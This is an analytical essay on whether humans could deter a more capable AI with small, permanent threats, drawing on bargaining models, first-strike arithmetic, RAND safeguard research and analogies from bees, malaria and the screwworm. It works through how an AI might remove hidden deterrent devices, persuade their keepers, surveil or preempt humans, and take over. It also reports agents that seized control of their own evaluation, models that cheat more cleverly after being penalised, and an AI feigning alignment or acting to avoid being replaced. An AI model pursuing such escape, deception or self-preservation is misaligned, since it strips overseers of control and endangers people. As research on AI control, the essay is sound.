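Two sides that agree on each side's odds of winning can still go to war if those odds are about to change. Suppose 100 units of resources are at stake every year for ten years. A war would waste 20 units in each remaining year, and the winner would keep the rest. At first each side has an even chance of winning, so by fighting at once humans can expect 40 units a year, or 400 over the ten years.

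From the second year on, the AI would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. It could then expect 72 units a year from fighting, so it would leave humans at most 28. Even if it gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would get only 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 in total, so they do better to fight immediately. The AI would promise them more than 40 a year to prevent that, and both sides would be better off with such a deal, but the AI would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

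If a threat outlasts this shift in power, it can make peace possible. Suppose it destroys a further 6 units a year if the AI wins a war. The AI's expected payoff from a later war then falls to 66.6 units a year, so humans can demand 33.4 a year, and peace could bring them just over 400 in total. If the contest lasted for centuries instead of ten years, the threat would have to destroy more than 13 units a year. This assumes that the AI still can't remove the threat once it is stronger.

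Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves. He gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The side gaining strength may also foresee such an attack and strike first.

Some agreements would themselves shift the balance of power. In Goldstein's example, an AI that lets people install an off switch becomes easier to defeat, so it has to expect worse terms in every later negotiation. Giving AIs a limited right to improve themselves would make them stronger, so people would have to expect worse terms. A small threat is easier for an AI to accept than an off switch in this respect, because it makes the AI's victory slightly less valuable without making it much less likely.

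### No court to enforce the deal

An AI and a company could sign a contract not to attack each other, but Salib and Goldstein point out that nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the contract by destroying humanity, no courts would remain, and perhaps no one would be left to sue. Baliga and Sjöström likewise find that enforcement problems make war more likely, because either side may exploit a peace treaty after signing it. A permanent threat is supposed to replace the court by penalising the AI even if no humans survive.

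The penalty can stay small only if both sides recognise it as a penalty and not as the start of an all-out war. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would lack what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. This is his third cause of war, after poor information and shifts in power. States at war, for example, have treated a coastline as a natural limit, and have refrained from using nuclear weapons because they expected their opponents to refrain too.

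In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. People would find it hard to be that confident about an AI with no cities, civilians or history of restraint. If they destroyed one data centre as a measured response, the AI might be unable to tell that they meant to stop at one.

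In 1955, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a remedy for nuclear war, a published list of the retaliation that each attack would bring. A small conditional threat against an AI could work in much the same way. Each human city might be matched with a particular cluster of computers, which would be destroyed if the AI attacked that city. Publishing the threat would make an overreaction less likely, but the AI could also use the list to decide which attacks were worthwhile, and attack a city whenever it would gain more than it lost with the computers.

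### Whether humans would stop at one demand

The AI has as much reason to doubt the humans' promises. Suppose it gives up 1 unit of value a year by leaving humans alone and would suffer a harm of 2 units a year if it didn't. Once it accepted, humans could use the same threat to demand some of its computers too. As long as the new demand took less than 1 unit a year, the AI would still lose less by giving in than by suffering the harm.

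Keeping the threat small limits how far people can abuse it to make new demands, since a harm of 2 can't enforce demands that take more than 2 from the AI. But if people made the harm 99 times the AI's gain from defiance, to discourage it from trying to remove the threat, they could also use the threat to enforce new demands up to 98 times as large as the original one.

An automatic device could constrain the humans as well as the AI if it reacted only to the killing of people and nobody could reprogram it. The AI could then safely refuse to hand over its computers. But to be sure of this, it would have to inspect the device closely, which might show it how to disarm the device.

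### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein think threats are the wrong place to start. They model current law, under which AIs are property and their owners may delete them, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
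| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI in this game already expects people to shut it down or retrain it, so a further penalty for bad behaviour would not deter it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against shutting AIs down would be a fragile solution to this. In one version of the game, people could promise an AI 1,500 for obeying them and keep 3,500, and both sides would accept. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this deal to leaving the AI alone, and only 3,999 would be available. An AI would also doubt the promise, since people could always gain by breaking it.

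One proposal would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce an exchange of that size. In the proposal's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

Those totals leave out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that holds only for a patient AI. If the AI values each exchange at 99 per cent of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the AI has to value each exchange at more than 99.94 per cent of the one before. Frequent trade makes this easier, because little time passes between exchanges.

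Trade doesn't remove the danger of a surprise attack either. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response. If a long future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If that future is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to one in six. Salib and Goldstein hope that changing the law would signal that people intend to cooperate.

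Some encouraging evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could not easily replace one another, which is the condition most in doubt with AI.

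The AI has to keep wanting something that humans can provide. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last even after AIs are better at every task, because of comparative advantage. For example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might be short of computer chips. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but it might prefer to pay people to do that and use all its chips to find primes. People don't need chips to live, so the AI can pay them in things it has plenty of.

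If the AI is short of energy instead, the argument fails. A worker who saves it 5 units of energy but needs 10 to stay alive is a net loss, however skilled. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would prefer to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also say rights would make no difference to an AI strong enough to overpower humanity with almost no loss to itself.

A commenter on *When the AI Dam Breaks*, a forum post that supports Salib and Goldstein's approach, thinks the approach would help in very few cases. He imagines a king who owns a trillion dollars in gold, does nothing useful with it, and has only three guards with batons. A billion poor subjects would not respect the king's property for long. The commenter expects AIs weak enough to respect human property to be weak enough for people to control anyway. Salib and Goldstein would dispute this, since they expect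 a wide range of AIs to be too strong to control but still have a lot to lose by fighting.

Within that range, trade works better than a threat. It gives the AI a reason to keep people alive and productive, it needs no device that might go off by accident, and it makes ordinary penalties possible, because an AI with property can lose some of it. Beyond that range, the AI no longer gains from trade, and only a threat could give it a selfish reason to spare people. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that trade and threats could be combined. A "dead hand" system, like the Russian one that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders had died, might destroy resources that an AI valued if the AI took over.

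### When the AI holds the threat

An AI could also deter humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a scenario at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in which AIs would be "holding us to ransom", the Indian newspaper Mint reported. AI systems disrupt American air traffic control for several weeks, and when the government tries to take them offline, they take over the internet to prevent it. People could then stop them only by shutting down the internet, which Russell thought would cost tens of trillions of dollars and kill thousands or even millions of people as supply chains collapsed.

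In reverse deterrence, the AI makes shutdown so costly that people decide against it. The human threat is already hard to believe because a shutdown would hurt people too. If it would cost $20 trillion, they have little reason to order one in response to $1 trillion of damage. The AI could then take whatever it wanted in amounts too small to justify a shutdown. It wouldn't even have to make people dependent on purpose, because every hospital and bank that came to rely on AI would make the human threat less credible.

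Russell was describing a possible scenario. If the AIs in it needed the internet to run, its collapse would hurt them too. People could also prepare by keeping essential services independent of AI and making it possible to shut down a few data centres at a time. A small threat has an advantage here, because people would be more likely to carry out a threat to close three data centres for a month than a threat to close the internet.

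### Whether a standing threat provokes an attack

An AI that is growing stronger usually has a reason to wait, because an attack will be easier later. But if it learns that people will finish installing a permanent threat next year, it has a reason to attack before then. The threat would cause the war it was meant to prevent, much as Iraq's reactor brought on the Israeli attack.

The danger continues after people install the device, because the AI may gain by trying to remove it. The patient AI in the earlier model does better to try once its chance of success exceeds 83 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a false alarm hardly changes that threshold. But if people use the threat to take an extra 0.9 a year from the AI, and keep taking it after a failed attempt, the threshold falls to 64 per cent.

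Defenders of the threat can reply that the AI already had a reason to attack. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI does better by attacking even without a special device, because it expects people to shut it down. People could also install the threat before the AI exists, so that it would have no chance to attack before the threat was in place. And if the prospect of the threat did provoke an attack, the AI would have to fight while it was still relatively weak, which might be better for humanity than an attack ten years later.

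The reply is strongest for a threat that is already in place and that people can't use for anything else. It is much weaker for a threat that a government is still building or can redirect whenever it wants something new from the AI.

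## What happens to the threat as the AI grows more capable

A threat that deters an AI this year may not deter it next year, even if the device hasn't changed. The earlier model kept four quantities fixed: the AI's yearly gain from defiance (*g*), the yearly harm (*h*), the one-off loss from trying to remove the threat (*R*), and the chance that the attempt works (*q*). As an AI becomes more capable, all four can change, mostly to the disadvantage of the people making the threat.

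### Gain, harm and removal

Suppose the harm is 10 a year and the AI would gain only 1 a year by defying the threat. If the gain keeps doubling while the harm stays the same, the gain overtakes the harm after about 3.3 doublings. How fast the gain grows depends largely on the demand. Sparing humans requires the AI to give up a roughly fixed amount, while a ban on expansion requires it to give up more as its reach grows. Even the humans' land could become more valuable to an AI that had learned to prove more theorems with each unit of electricity. But the computers that humans threaten to destroy would then also be more productive, so the harm might grow along with the gain.

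The harm also shrinks as a share of everything the AI owns, but in the model that alone does not weaken the threat. Faster repairs are a bigger problem. If the AI learns to rebuild a sabotaged chip factory in a month instead of a year, a harm of 10 falls to about 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1.

Removing the threat is likely to become worthwhile for the AI before simply defying it does. The table shows a patient AI (discount factor 0.99) that faces a harm of 10 a year. Each time its abilities double, its gain from defiance doubles, while its loss from attempting removal (50 at first) and the chance that the attempt fails (80 per cent at first) both halve. We made these rates up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

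| Doublings | Yearly gain from defiance | Chance that removal works | Chance needed for removal to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 85% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 8 | 90% | 56% |

The AI should attempt removal after two doublings, when defying the threat and accepting the harm would still be a mistake. If the gain had stayed at 1, removal would have been worthwhile only after four doublings, so a modest demand makes the threat last longer. Reducing the resources needed for removal has little effect when the gain is 1. Even if the attempt took no resources, the AI would need a 91 per cent chance of success to make it worthwhile.

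Models already show hints of this in how they respond to penalties. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He also described how AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. In his view, this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to seize power more widely. To remove a penalty, an AI would have to do roughly what these agents did and gain control of the system judging it.

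### The threshold for striking first

The nuclear strategists' version of this problem is whether to strike first and hope to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

*V* is the value of winning, π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival before it can retaliate, *I* is the value of the resources the attacker uses on the strike whether or not it works, and *D* is the ruinous harm the attacker suffers if it fails. The formula comes from setting the expected result of a strike, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, equal to zero, the value of waiting in peace. Tan applies the formula to nuclear rivals, and we extend it to an AI and humanity. It matches the earlier model's condition for removal if *V*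 and *D* are the discounted totals of the gain and the harm, and *I* is the value of the resources used in the attempt.

With *I* at 0.1 and *D* at 1, the threshold is 1.2 when the strike has a 50 per cent chance of working and about 0.11 when it has a 99 per cent chance. The last column of the table shows what happens if humans respond by doubling the punishment.

| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Threshold if ruin costs 1 | Threshold if ruin costs 2 |
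|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Doubling the punishment does little to deter an AI that is nearly certain of success. As the AI improves, people therefore gain more by making the device harder to disarm than by making it more destructive.

Tan uses the nuclear case only as a contrast. The paper is about countries or companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. If one of them deploys an AI that turns out to be misaligned, everyone suffers, including those who waited. The harm therefore cancels out when a competitor compares deploying first with waiting. With the same *I*, an even chance that the AI is safe, and nothing for the loser, a competitor should deploy first once the prize is worth 0.2, however bad the ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range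 in which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this range widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

A threat against several AIs at once could fail in a similar way. Suppose a device would wreck every data centre on Earth if any AI attacked people. An AI that expected a rival to attack anyway would expect the damage whether or not it attacked too, so the threat would give it no reason to hold back. To avoid this, the device would have to identify the attacker and spare the other AIs, which is harder than detecting an attack.

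Tan's result also suggests that fear of disaster may not slow AI development enough to give people time to prepare a threat. The result depends on the race having already begun. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which competitors can settle on restraint before the race starts if the expected damage from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

### Watching people instead of killing them

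An AI could also end the threat without hurting anyone. In a forum discussion about whether AIs that ruled the world would bother to kill humans, one participant argued that the AIs could assign each person many small, superintelligent police drones, which would watch the person constantly and physically prevent anything dangerous. The AIs would also build similar controls into every computer and robot. People could live their lives and be very rich, but they could never damage the AIs. The participant thought this would use a tiny part of the solar system's resources.

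The arithmetic supports that, at least for an AI that has spread beyond Earth. If the drones used a kilowatt for each of eight billion people, they would need 8 trillion watts, about 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. But 8 trillion watts is more than twice the electricity the world now generates, so it would be a serious burden for an AI still confined to Earth. Such an AI might watch only the people it considered dangerous.

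Surveillance on this scale removes the humans' leverage, because they can't threaten to press a switch they can't reach. It also removes one motive for killing them, since the AI no longer has to worry about what they might do. But the AI could still gain a little by taking their land and energy, and no threat would deter it. People would be safe only if the AI cared about them at least slightly or never got around to taking those resources.

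The switches implanted in people would be especially easy to defeat in this way, because the drones could keep the carriers alive and stop anyone from implanting switches in new ones. A device that reacted to a loss of freedom would be harder to get around, but its designers would have to decide how much surveillance counts as captivity. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. An AI could look for forms of control that the designers had left out.

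Another participant in the discussion doubted that the drones could contain people for 10³⁶ years, a guess at how long life could last in this universe. In that time, a mathematical genius might work out in their head how to build a superintelligence and find somewhere to run it that the drones didn't watch. If the chance of such an escape were one in a trillion each year, the total chance would be about 0.5 per cent over the five billion years the Sun has left, but escape would be practically certain over 10³⁶ years. An AI with a discount factor even slightly below one would ignore nearly all of that later risk.

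The doubter argued that even a small danger from humans could give the AI reason to kill them, if killing them is easy enough. Humanity's remaining ability to harm the AI therefore protects people only if killing them sets off the harm. If people could harm the AI only while they were alive and free, that ability would be a reason to kill them.

### Deals that expire

A bargain could fail in the same way as a threat, once the AI no longer needs it. Bengio and colleagues think an AI that wanted to preserve itself might make a deal with people that benefited both sides, if it was useful to them but too weak to disempower them. They expect the deal to last only until the AI could take over. Peace between two nuclear-armed countries is stable because each can destroy the other, and it stops being stable if one of them finds a reliable way to destroy the other safely.

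They think an invasive species is a better comparison for AI than a predator, because developers design AI to do the things that people do, and an invasive species can displace the natives without losing anything. The comparison with predators is more hopeful because a predator needs its prey to survive.

The AI's behaviour would give little warning of when a deal would expire, because a weak AI with hostile aims has good reason to pretend to share human goals until it can act on its own. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI might act before it was ready if it learned that a new version was about to replace it. Companies replace their models often, so this situation could arise many times before any AI was capable of a takeover. A persistent harm might also matter little to a model that expected to be gone within months, unless it cared what happened to its work afterwards.

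A threat meant to be permanent does not need a balance of power, but it too can end once the AI is able to remove it. Even a few years of deterrence could be useful if people used them to learn how to control the AI's motives, though a temporary threat is a much more modest proposal than a permanent one.

### What a superintelligence still can't do

A defender of permanent threats needs at least one obstacle that the AI cannot overcome as it improves. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarises a RAND report on possible obstacles of this kind in computation, information theory and physics. They hypothesise that safeguards based on these limits could stop, delay or expose even a superintelligent attacker, though they don't claim that people could build a perfect defence.

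In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange messages that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. If AIvan can find stored keys, they move the keys offline. If it can pick up stray radio signals, they shield their equipment. As it becomes more capable still, they adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers, and finally a one-time pad. This is a string of truly random digits, as long as the message, which Alice adds to the message and never uses again. Suppose she adds a random three-digit number to each three-digit location and keeps only the last three digits of the sum. An eavesdropper who sees 582 learns nothing about the location, however intelligent it is, because every location from 000 to 999 could have produced that number.

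Ordinary codes can also withstand faster computers if their keys are made longer. Each extra binary digit in a random key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so ten more digits cancel ten doublings in the AI's speed. A 256-digit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried 10³⁰ of them every second would need more than 10³⁹ years to try them all. An AI might find a mathematical way to break an ordinary code without trying every key, but no such shortcut exists for a one-time pad.

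Cryptography would protect some parts of a threat very well. If a device acts unless it receives a secret signal each month, an AI could not forge the signal through greater intelligence alone. People could divide the secret among many holders so that no small group of them would know anything useful about it. But cryptography protects only information. The AI could still force the holders to send the signal, or search for the physical device and destroy it.

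The people are an obvious weakness. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a superintelligence in a box and often talked a human gatekeeper into letting it out. Against this kind of worry, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain and that each attempt risks discovery, especially if several people have to approve an action. If each of ten people had an independent 50 per cent chance of giving in, the AI would persuade all ten about once in a thousand attempts. The chances might not be independent, though, since an argument that persuades one person may well persuade the rest.

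Human attackers can already get past many air gaps and shielded rooms, mostly by exploiting mistakes in how people build systems. Replacing the world's weak equipment could take years. If the AI's abilities rose quickly, people would have to defend against it with the equipment they already had.

Delay also helps a deterrent less than it helps a defence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make the attacker spend more time, computing power or energy, which in the model means raising *R*. A patient AI cares little about spending these resources once, so most of the deterrence has to come from the chance of failing and suffering the penalty. Their safeguards could therefore help most by detecting attempts, provided that something still responds when they do.

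In a separate RAND paper on fighting an AI that has already spread around the world, Vermeer is more pessimistic. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable. Some would seriously disrupt essential services and probably still fail, because the internet has so many alternative routes. He also considers "digital vermin", specialised programs that hunt the rogue AI, but calls them speculative and warns that people might lose control of them as well. He asks whether a tool could defeat the AI, which is a higher standard than a small threat has to meet. Vermin that used up a little of the AI's computing power could be a persistent harm, if people could call them off in return for good behaviour and the AI couldn't get rid of them itself.

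### Harms that grow, hide or get replaced

Growth can even strengthen a threat if the harm is a fixed share of what the AI has and the resources needed to spare humans stay the same. Suppose the AI produces a billion units a year, sparing humans takes 2 units a year, and the threat would destroy a billionth of the AI's output. The harm is 1 unit, which is too small to deter the AI. After output doubles twice, the harm is 4 units, and the threat works. The forum participant who proposed the drones made the related point that concerns about alien civilisations or about living in a simulation involve everything the AI has, so they could easily outweigh the resources needed to keep humans alive.

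Most physical threats would not grow with the AI in this way. A bomb beside a data centre does the same damage however many data centres the AI builds elsewhere. The threat of a simulator switching off the whole world would grow with the AI's possessions, but it depends on the AI believing that it might be in a simulation, and by then it may have better evidence about that.

Uncertainty about hidden threats could also outlast the threats themselves. An AI that had disarmed every device it knew of might still suspect there was another. If defiance would gain it 1 unit of benefit and a surviving device would do it 100 units of harm, it should hold back as long as it thought the chance of such a device was above 1 per cent.

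The AI could reduce that chance by searching. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden device, and that each search would find an existing device 90 per cent of the time. After one search that finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9 per cent, and after a second to just under 1 per cent. If the harm were raised to a million, the AI would need only six such searches before defying the threat. These figures assume that the searches are independent, and a device hidden by an unusual method might escape all of them. But the AI could search while still complying, and each improvement in its abilities would make the searches more thorough.

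People could also replace old threats with new ones, much as Alice and Bob add another layer whenever AIvan improves. Suppose the threatened harm starts at ten times the AI's gain from defiance, and the gain doubles every six months. Without replacements, the AI would gain more than it lost by simply defying the threat after about 20 months. If people doubled the harm every year, it would reach that point after a little over three years. To keep the threat working indefinitely, they would have to double the harm every six months too, presumably with help from other AIs they trusted. The target AI would also have to let them continue, and it might attack first if it could see a stronger threat coming.

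### How fast capabilities are rising

Whether people could keep replacing threats depends on how fast AI improves. Several forecasters shortened their estimates in late 2026, mainly because of a 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that using AI in research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

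Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. METR saw no major obstacle that would slow progress over the following twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

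The data could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone would allow this reading, but thinks the results from unreleased models rule it out. A jump might be worse for deterrence than steady acceleration. If people planned to renew a threat every year, the AI could outgrow it between renewals.

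In his first Hinton Lecture, Christiano said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be close to even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that such numbers don't come from a quantitative model. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, by which time there could be billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development does not slow.

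Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) similarly all expect, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 per cent. Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

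Other evidence points to slower progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. The full title of METR's own 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse at tasks needing judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

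METR's best-known chart shows the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its original version, that length doubled about every four months. Task length is a different measure from the one that must double 3.3 times before defiance becomes worthwhile, so we can't multiply the two figures and conclude that a threat would last 13 months. An AI that can finish a two-week programming task instead of a one-week task has not necessarily doubled what it would gain from the humans' land, or halved its chance of failing to find a hidden device. Most of the tasks also have clear answers and no human opponents. But a threat could equally fail sooner than the chart suggests, since a single software flaw might let an AI disable a thousand switches on the same day.

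An AI's skill and its physical independence could also grow at very different rates. Christiano told Patel that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre might be impossible for people to control. Such an AI might be able to find hidden devices or persuade their keepers to surrender them within weeks, but it would still need electricity from power stations that people maintain. If its abilities rose suddenly, its dependence on human labour could therefore outlast any secret weapon, but only until it had enough robots to maintain the stations.

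## Cases where weak parties held off strong ones with small harms

Nobody has tried to deter a superintelligence, so people who argue about it borrow examples from animals, diseases and wars. Bees and mosquitoes, for example, both thrive alongside humans, who could exterminate them, though mosquitoes may not thrive for much longer. What a case implies for an AI depends on whether the harm stopped when the stronger side held back, whether that side needed the weaker one, what else restrained it, and how quickly it found a way around the harm.

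### Bees and mosquitoes

A honeybee stings mainly when something disturbs it or its nest, so people can avoid most stings by keeping their distance. This small conditional threat is credible, even though a honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, because the bee reacts by instinct without considering whether stinging is worthwhile.

A forum essay on power-seeking AI uses the hypothetical example of bees in 10,000 BC worrying that humans would wipe them out. The essay argues that the bees would have overestimated the danger, because humans turned out to need pollinators, and that a misaligned AI might also find people worth keeping.

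Bees' usefulness protects them from people more than their sting does. Beekeepers use veils and smoke to get past the sting and take the honey, but they keep the colony alive because it will make more next year. Wasps sting too, but few people see any use in them, and householders who find a nest often have it destroyed. An AI that still depended on human labour would likewise have a reason to keep people alive, but it could also take most of what they produced.

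The essay's jellyfish example comes closer to a case where the weak party has nothing to offer. Swimmers have little use for jellyfish, but moving along the beach takes less effort than clearing the sea. Swimmers can do this as long as there is plenty of sea elsewhere, and an AI that could use the rest of the solar system might avoid humans for the same reason. The essay adds that greater capability makes both avoidance and extermination easier, so it doesn't make extermination more likely. But avoiding a weaker species also means giving up the place where it lives, and a more capable AI might find more uses for that place. The essay concedes that people have harmed many rainforest species through indifference alone.

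Mosquitoes bite people whether or not people leave them alone, because the females of most species need blood to produce eggs. In a forum exchange about trade between unequal parties, one participant said that humans are becoming powerful enough to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if trade were possible. Another replied that feeding mosquitoes stored cattle blood would be easier than eradicating them and would avoid the environmental damage. On this view, the only obstacle to the trade is that people can't explain the offer to a mosquito.

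Suppose that feeding the mosquitoes takes *b* resources every year and eradicating them takes *E* once. With an annual discount factor of 0.99, eradication is the better choice if *E* is less than 100*b*. As the second participant pointed out, the choice stays the same if technology halves both amounts. But technology could make eradication easier without making feeding easier, and that could change the choice.

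The first participant objected that this was a poor model of a deal with an AI. Mosquitoes would be offering to stop a harm, whereas people use space and sunlight that an AI could use for something else, and killing them would take the AI only a one-time effort. A small threat would partly answer that objection, because people would then have a harm to withhold. They could also tell the AI what it had to do to avoid the harm, which mosquitoes can't.

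### Malaria and quinine

For centuries, disease kept most Europeans out of the interior of West Africa. Nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone in the 1820s and early 1830s died each year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. When Britain sent an expedition up the Niger in 1841, fever killed at least 40 of the roughly 150 Europeans within months. These losses were small for Britain as a whole, but most governments would not accept them for land they could do without.

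Chemists isolated quinine, a treatment for malaria, from cinchona bark in 1820. In 1854, William Baikie took a steamer up the Niger and its tributary the Benue and gave his crew quinine to prevent the disease. All twelve Europeans aboard survived. European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa around 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914. Quinine was only one reason for this expansion. It did nothing against yellow fever, and the invaders also had steamers and much better guns.

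Malaria resembled a conditional threat in one respect, because Europeans who stayed at home did not catch it. But it killed peaceful traders and missionaries as readily as conquerors, and nobody could offer to call it off in return for good behaviour. Europeans also profited without going inland, by staying on their ships or in coastal forts and buying slaves, and later palm oil, from African merchants. The disease protected territory much better than it protected people, millions of whom the traders shipped across the Atlantic. An AI facing a threat that guarded only human land might similarly reach its goals through human intermediaries.

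The Europeans needed those merchants as long as they couldn't safely travel inland themselves. Quinine reduced that dependence by protecting the Europeans, without removing malaria from Africa. The disease still killed 610,000 people worldwide in 2024, most of them in Africa, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. An AI could likewise protect itself by moving its computers out of reach or hardening them, without removing the humans' devices.

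Three decades passed between the isolation of quinine and Baikie's voyage, and about three more before the main rush for territory. That might have been enough time to prepare another defence, but African states could not make malaria resist quinine, and most could not obtain weapons to match the invaders'. People facing an AI could at least try to replace a failing threat, though they might have much less time.

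### The screwworm's defeat and return

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, wildlife, pets and occasionally people. Its harm is unconditional, since ranchers can't reduce it by leaving the fly alone. They also have no use for the fly, so their best option is to remove it.

Governments have eliminated wild fly populations by breeding large numbers of flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from aircraft. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that don't hatch. If a million wild flies would otherwise multiply fivefold each generation, and people release nine million sterile ones each time, only one mating in ten is fertile at first and the wild population halves. Each later release of the same size has a greater effect because fewer wild flies remain. The sterile flies outnumber them by eighteen to one at the second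 release, and the population falls to about 130,000, then 9,500, then 50, and then none.

According to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, the campaign began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962, then moved south through Mexico and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* reports that, at the peak, aircraft released about 115 million sterile flies a week over Guatemala alone. The United States considered the screwworm eradicated in 1966, but locally acquired cases continued in the Southwest until 1982, and a separate outbreak in the Florida Keys ended only in 2017.

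The fly survived in South America. Panama and the United States kept it there for about two decades with a barrier of sterile flies near the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia. *Of cattle and humans* (Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer, 2026) attributes the barrier's failure to illegal cattle trading and ranching, reduced monitoring during the coronavirus pandemic, and disrupted supplies. Cases surged in Panama in 2023 and spread north through Central America and Mexico. On 3 June 2026, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) confirmed the first detection of the current US outbreak, in a three-week-old calf in Texas.

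KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports 191 animal infestations by 29 November, 104 of them that month. Two plants, in Panama and Mexico, together produce about 200 million sterile flies a week. Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) says this is too few for the area now affected. When the department moved some releases to Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas. A new plant in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027 but will need time to reach full production.

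A shortage of sterile flies matters so much because releases that would eliminate one wild population can fail to stop a larger one from growing. With the invented figures above, nine million sterile flies a generation would eliminate a million wild ones, but a wild population above 2.25 million would still grow.

The screwworm's return is the best evidence among these cases that a persistent harm can outlast a much stronger opponent's efforts to remove it. People had pushed the fly out of a continent, but part of the population stayed beyond their reach, and the fly came back when they relaxed their efforts. An AI that contained humans without killing them would also have to keep up its precautions for as long as they lived. But the AI might be less likely than several governments to neglect a barrier, and people might not recover as quickly as flies that can lay hundreds of eggs at a time.

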